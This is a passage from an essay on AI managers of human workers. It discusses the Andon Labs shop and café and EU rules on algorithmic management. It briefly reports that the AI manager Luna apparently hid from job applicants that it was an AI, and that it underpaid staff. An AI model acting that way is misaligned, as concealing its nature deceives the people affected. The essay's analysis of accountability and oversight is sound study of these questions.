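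Suppose instead that Luna can act on principles. In its April post it wrote that dismissing someone was serious because a livelihood was at stake. This is weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing can produce such a sentence whether or not livelihoods affect its decisions. Luna's conduct is more informative. It closed the shop so that someone could have a day off, which is hardly treating staff as mere tools for profit. But in the interviews it put the need for applicants ahead of their right to know.

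An employee who wanted to blame Luna would also have to decide what to blame. If the lab has replaced the model, the one that recommended the dismissal no longer runs the shop, even though the tablet still shows the name Luna. People can hold a company responsible after all its managers have changed because it keeps its contracts, its money and its procedures for putting things right. Luna has no money of its own to compensate anyone.

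### The company as the user

Long before AI agents existed, corporations led philosophers to ask whether something other than a human being can act and be responsible. In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that a company's rules about who decides what, and on which grounds, turn the acts of individuals into acts of the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a more detailed theory in *Group Agency* (2011), partly by showing that a group's conclusion can differ from what most of its members think.

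A company's three directors might have to decide whether to dismiss a cashier, under a rule that they do so if and only if she was persistently late and had proper warning. The first director thinks both are true. The second thinks she was persistently late but had no proper warning, and the third thinks she had the warning but wasn't persistently late. If they vote on each question separately, they find by two votes to one that she was persistently late, and by the same margin that she had proper warning, so the rule requires them to dismiss her. Yet two of the three directors think she should stay, so it is most accurate to say that the company concluded she should go.

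A company that puts software in one of those positions still has a decision structure, so French's argument extends to it fairly easily. Andon Labs chose Luna, gave it authority and kept the power to overrule it. Courts may take a similar view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employee whom Luna underpaid should likewise be able to claim the difference from Andon Labs.

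Perhaps nobody at the lab intended Luna to hide that it was an AI, but a company can still be at fault for failing to give an obvious instruction. If its researchers read the transcripts and let the calls continue, nondisclosure became company policy.

Andon Labs never expected the shop to make a profit, according to The Next Web. It wanted to learn how an AI manager fails, a purpose that Luna's instructions don't mention, and each lost rota or forgotten handbook gave it something to publish. The staff therefore served the company's research by having Luna as their boss, as well as its shop by selling candles. This makes the company the most convincing answer to the question of who uses them. That doesn't condemn it, because research on people is permissible when they know about it, agree to it and can stop, and guaranteed pay makes it easier to refuse. But the company owed its staff an explanation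 of the research as well as their wages.

### Rule by nobody

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a third possibility, that no one can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine because they control it. But if it learns from experience, its makers and operators may be unable to predict what it will do, and he argued that it is then unfair to hold them responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons. If one deliberately kills surrendering soldiers, the programmer didn't choose this, the commander didn't order it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense.

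Hannah Arendt described a human version in *On Violence* (1970). She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it the most tyrannical kind of rule, because nobody answers for what happens. A worker who takes orders from a cruel foreman can at least hate him, argue with him or hope to shame him. If nobody is responsible for the order, there is nobody she can blame and nobody who can respect her.

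Taken literally, this answer means that nobody uses the worker merely as a means, because the manager isn't anybody. It would also mean that the manager can't wrong her, just as a flood that ruins her house can't. But unlike a flood, the manager gives orders that she must obey to keep her wages. Some person arranged for her to obey them, and that person can fail to treat her as an end by leaving nobody accountable to her.

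Suppose a holding company buys 500 shops, puts an AI agent in charge of each and employs nobody to read the logs. One agent dismisses a cashier in Leeds for a theft she didn't commit. The holding company says it knew nothing about her, and the developer says it only supplied the model. Both may be telling the truth. But the holding company knew nothing because it chose not to look, and that doesn't excuse it, just as being too drunk to see a cyclist doesn't excuse a drunk driver. Gaps in responsibility like this mostly come from how people organise a business, and they can close them by naming someone who must answer for each shop.

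There was no such gap at Andon Market, because the lab was the employer, reviewed the recommendation and could have refused it. That review doesn't fit the lab's stated goal, which Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, a profile by an investor, gives as "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". The employee had someone to complain to only because the lab hadn't reached that goal.

The way people talk about AI managers can also make an accountability gap look real. The shop's website presents Luna as its "Owner", although Andon Labs signed the lease. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, by Krass, describes an experiment led by Emma Wiles of Boston University in which treating AI agents as employees shifted accountability away from humans. The headline "An AI fired someone" may have a similar effect, because readers who accept it are less likely to ask what the people at the lab did.

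People can also be blamed for the failures of an automated system they barely control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In June, two visitors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The employee had to disappoint them in person because of a failure that only the lab could fix.

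### Carrying out an AI's plan

Petersson expects AIs to become employers of humans, and Andon Labs argues that AI is improving faster at digital tasks than at controlling robots. If that continues, more people may do physical work planned by an AI. This would reverse Aristotle's picture of self-weaving shuttles, in which tools do the manual work.

For someone restocking shelves, working under an AI manager may differ little from working at an ordinary firm. A supermarket assistant already follows a plan from people at head office she has never met, and may not know whether a person or a program chose where the soup goes. Her objections to low pay, unpredictable shifts or instructions she can't question would be the same either way. As long as the AI works for a company, she is also still working towards ends that people have chosen, however indirectly.

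The case would be different if an AI agent kept its earnings and pursued ends that no person had given it or could change. The worker might still agree to work for it, and if she knew the terms and could leave, the consent tests would give no reason to stop her. But people who work for a firm can appeal to its owners, who have lives of their own and can understand what a lost wage means to someone else. With an agent like that, she might have a contract but no one to appeal to. Neither Luna nor Mona is close to being such an agent, because Andon Labs funds them and can switch them off.

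Mona's café gives a better idea of what AI-managed work is like now. Mona advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, and Fortune reports that the café passed a labour inspection. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas later set up a "Hall of Shame", a shelf displaying Mona's strangest purchases to customers.

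The baristas did more than carry out orders. They knew things about the kitchen that Mona didn't, and they could refuse a silly instruction or laugh at their manager in public without losing their jobs. The labourer in Taylor's pig-iron story had a human boss and was not allowed to talk back. A better AI manager would make fewer mistakes with eggs, so its staff might have fewer reasons to correct it. The company that employs them would decide whether they could still overrule it when it was wrong.

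## European rules on digital management and what they protect

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, gives people who work through delivery and ride-hailing apps rights over how software manages them. It limits the freedom of the companies that run these apps to decide, as Andon Labs could, whether workers have anyone to appeal to. Governments have to turn a directive into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026.

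The word "dignity" occurs only once in the directive, in an introductory paragraph that cites every worker's right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to working conditions "which respect his or her health, safety and dignity". Its absence from the articles may be an advantage. Judges who had to decide whether an app had reduced a courier to a mere object would face the same vagueness as in the German object formula, but they can easily check whether she received written reasons by the day she lost her account.

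### Four countries out of 27

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch staff, reports that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft law.

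The delay matters because a worker can't normally rely on a directive against a private company until her own country has put it into law. A courier in Vilnius therefore has rights that a courier in Berlin lacks, even if both ride for the same app. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for being late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also worry that some governments plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive states that it does not give governments valid grounds for doing so.

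For many workers, the most valuable rule may be the presumption of employment. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that she is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. These workers would gain more from the minimum wage than from an explanation of the algorithm.

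Other countries may eventually follow. In 2026 the International Labour Organization, which declared in 1944 that labour is not a commodity, adopted its first convention on platform work. The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it.

### Secret rules and forbidden data

Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers in plain language which data its software uses, how much the main factors count, and how their own behaviour affects its decisions. It must give them this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Applicants must have it before selection begins. Luna's applicants received less information than this.

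This would help the courier who accepted 4.10 euros for a delivery. The directive expressly covers the pricing of individual jobs, so the company would have to tell her that it uses her past choices to set her fee. It wouldn't have to stop using them, so the rule addresses the secrecy but not her need for the money.

Article 7 goes beyond disclosure and bans platforms from collecting or using some data. A platform may not use its software to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or her private conversations, or to collect data about her while she is neither working nor offering to work. It may not use the software to predict whether she will join a strike, or to infer details such as her health, religion or migration status. It also may not use the software to identify her by searching for her face in a database of other people's, but it may compare her face with her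 own stored photograph to check that nobody else is using her account.

The directive's introduction states that consent to data processing "cannot be assumed to be freely given" in platform work, because many workers can't refuse without suffering for it. Platforms should therefore not rely on consent. This is close to Kleingeld's view of agreements made under pressure, but lawmakers drew a different conclusion. They banned some uses of data outright and let companies justify the rest on other grounds, such as needing the data to perform the contract, instead of requiring genuine consent. A platform therefore can't process a worker's private conversations even if she agrees, but it can record her delivery times without her consent.

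In a related ban, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited all employers since February 2025 from using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre can't use software to detect anger in an agent's voice, for example. The Commission interprets the ban as applying to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it probably doesn't cover a program that searches the agent's typed messages for signs of frustration. If the agent worked through a platform, Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive would cover the messages too.

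Most people would see why the voice software is objectionable even if it worked well and the agent knew about it. She agreed to be polite to customers, but if software also grades how she feels, she has to manage her feelings for her employer all day, with no obvious point at which she has done enough. Kant's rule that a servant's work must be definite in kind and amount gives one reason to forbid such grading.

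### Decisions that need a person

Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other decision that is equally damaging to her. This rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows exceptions, and stricter than the argument drawn from Darwall, under which software could suspend an account if a hearing soon followed.

Article 11 adds a right to an explanation of any decision that software has taken or "supported". The word "supported" extends the right to decisions in which a person took part, which closes the gap that Metikoš criticised in the Dutch rulings. The worker may also discuss the decision with a contact person at the company. If the company closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the company has two weeks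 to reply.

The deadlines are poorly coordinated. The company must correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from the worker's request for a review to reply. A driver who loses his account on 1 March and asks for a review on 10 March may have to wait until 24 March for an answer, nine days after the deadline for correcting the decision.

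Mistakes seem common enough to make asking for a review worthwhile. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Companies later cleared nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of all respondents. The survey doesn't show how often European platforms make such mistakes.

California came close to adopting a similar rule in 2025, when its legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on software when disciplining or dismissing someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its restrictions were too broad and that firms would have to give notice of even harmless tools. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, Senate Bill 947, in 2026. The vetoed bill would have required less than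 the directive does, but it would have protected warehouse and office workers as well as drivers.

### Pace and power

A fair explanation does little to help a worker who has to ride too fast. Article 12 forbids platforms to use their software in a way that "puts undue pressure" on workers or endangers their physical or mental health. Platforms must also assess the risks of accidents and strain and take steps to prevent them. This is one of the few rules here that could lead a platform to lower a target, but the directive doesn't define "undue", so inspectors and courts will have to decide whether, for instance, a bonus for 30 deliveries in a shift counts as undue pressure.

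Other articles address the company's power over the whole workforce. Simet and Bacciarelli recall that in 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had reduced workers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. The system penalised strikers without any manager having to threaten them. A single worker who saw fewer shifts could hardly have discovered why, but a union that compared many workers' records might have.

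Article 13 therefore requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce such systems or change them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for talking to one another, and may not monitor it. The directive protects people who use these rights from dismissal, a protection the laundry worker with no savings did not have.

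| Wrong | The directive's answer | Platform employee | Self-employed on a platform | Warehouse employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The company explains how its software weighs data | Yes | Yes | Partly, under data protection law |
| Decisions nobody answers for | A person decides on suspension or dismissal, and the worker gets reasons | Yes | Yes, though some lack the right to reasons and review under Article 11 | A weaker right, under the GDPR |
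| Excessive pace | No undue pressure from software | Yes | No | General safety law only |
| Unaccountable power | The company consults representatives about its systems | Yes | No | General consultation law only |

The gaps in protection for self-employed people are odd. A courier who truly works for herself can refuse jobs, so she may need less protection from pressure. But if the app ranks her below couriers who never refuse, she is under the same pressure as an employee and just as likely to have a cycling accident.

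### Warehouses, shops and offices

The directive covers only platforms that organise work at a customer's request, so it would not help an Amazon picker or the staff of Andon Labs' Stockholm café. The AI Act will help some of these workers. It classes much of the AI used for hiring, dismissing and monitoring people as high-risk. Employers will have to tell workers before they use such a system and make sure that people oversee it. Pape notes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Act requires less of employers than of the companies that supply the software. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027.

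Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that some software will escape the Act because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI. For example, a program that fills a rota by fixed rules can still give a mother three late shifts in a row.

The Commission wants to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act, which it had not yet formally proposed at the end of November. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped it would adopt the proposal in early December. The aims published in July are to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). By late August, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several laws (Angene, *The EU Quality Jobs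 Act*, 2026).

Unions want more than this. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) called in January for binding EU legislation on algorithmic management. In a later statement carried by industriAll Europe, it called the Commission's July plans "not ambitious enough" and argued that measures short of legislation wouldn't help workers in poor conditions. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) also asked the Commission for new rules, which Pape summarises as a directive on transparency, human oversight, data protection and consultation. But the director of a Finnish trade union office in Brussels told Demokraatti (*Pomoni on algoritmi*, 2026) that she feared the political climate would weaken the rules.

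BusinessEurope, which represents employers, thinks that job quality in Europe is already generally good. In Pape's summary, it warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness, and that criteria for good jobs could create a hierarchy in which some jobs look inferior. The second concern deserves more sympathy than unions may want to give it, because an official list of bad jobs could insult the people who do them. But it doesn't apply to a rule that pickers must know how software is used to evaluate them, since that rule doesn't rank jobs.

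Even if the proposal is strong, workers will have to wait years for the rules to take effect. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, the deadline for national laws under rules proposed this winter would be the end of 2031.

### A reviewer with two minutes

Suppose a platform's software flags 240 drivers a day, and one employee has eight hours to decide whether to suspend them, or two minutes for each driver. He sees a score and the evidence the software selected, and if he disagrees, he has to explain why to his manager. Most of the flags are right. After a month he will probably be confirming them without much thought, and the platform can still truthfully report that a human made every decision.

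The directive partly addresses this by requiring platforms to provide enough staff for oversight, with the training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not punish them for using that authority. This protects a reviewer who is afraid to disagree, but not the drivers whose reviewer is bored or can't tell whether the software is wrong. In the OECD survey, managers' most common concern was unclear accountability when a decision goes wrong, followed by being unable to follow the software's logic. Someone who can't follow the logic can check a decision only by going back to the facts, which takes more than two minutes.

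Written reasons help less than they used to, because software can produce a fluent and specific letter in seconds. The contact person may not help much either, because the directive requires them to be competent to discuss and clarify the decision but doesn't clearly require that they be able to change it. A driver could therefore describe the frightened passenger to a sympathetic employee who can't reopen the account, while the person who closed it never hears about the passenger. That conversation wouldn't meet the regulators' standard for human involvement under the GDPR.

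This shows only that a platform can review decisions badly and still look compliant, not that review is useless. Airports test the people who screen luggage by adding images of weapons to the X-rays. A platform could similarly test its reviewers by giving them false flags and counting how many they confirm. The directive already requires an evaluation of automated decisions at least every two years, involving workers' representatives, who could ask for such a test. A simpler safeguard, except in emergencies, would be for the reviewer to speak to the driver before deciding, as Uber did with the fourth driver in the Dutch case. The conversation would usually give the reviewer information that the software didn't have.

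### Knowing the target

A second objection is that even an excellent review can leave an unreasonable target in place. Suppose an app offers the best shifts to couriers who complete 25 deliveries in an evening, and explains this clearly. A courier who managed 22 asks for a review. Someone takes the time to check the record carefully, confirms the number, and writes her a courteous letter. The company has respected all her individual rights, but she still has to ride faster than is safe to get the best shifts. Aloisi and De Stefano make this complaint about data protection law, because a system can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. The French rulings on Amazon's scanners had the same limit.

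The ban on undue pressure does apply to the target, but it helps only employees, and only if an inspector is willing to say that 25 is too many. A more philosophical reply is that the law shouldn't try to change an employer's purposes, because the Formula of Humanity limits what a company may do to people in pursuit of profit but doesn't require it to pursue something else. That seems right, but the courier isn't asking the company to give up profit. She wants a say in how hard she must work to produce it, and an individual right to an explanation doesn't give her one.

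Consultation comes nearer to the real voice Anderson wanted workers to have in how a firm is run, but it is a weak version because the company only has to listen. If workers' representatives say that a target of 25 deliveries is dangerous, the company can still keep it. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover the system's design. According to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body at the OECD, 63 per cent of the firms in the OECD survey claimed to consult workers, but they mainly consulted managers.

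Employers may fear that a stronger voice for workers would reduce the productivity gains they bought the software for. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez describes a laboratory experiment that the OECD ran with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers could adjust the simulation to change both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council, which German employees elect to represent them, then discussed how the system should be designed. Milanez reports that such consultations can produce agreement on a design that participants judge to improve jobs while preserving the firm's productivity gains.

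This is encouraging, but it rests on the participants' judgment that the gains would survive, not on a measurement of what the firms would produce with the agreed design. People who have just reached a compromise may be inclined to think well of it. Aloisi and De Stefano overstate this evidence when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains". A company could test this by installing the agreed design in one plant and the supplier's original in a similar one, then comparing output, injuries and resignations after a year.

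The experiment's German setting may matter too, because employers in Germany generally can't introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance without the works council's agreement. Managers there are used to negotiating with representatives who can refuse, and may make better offers as a result. The Platform Work Directive doesn't give representatives that power, so the experiment may be better evidence of what workers can achieve with a veto than of what they will get from a right to be consulted.
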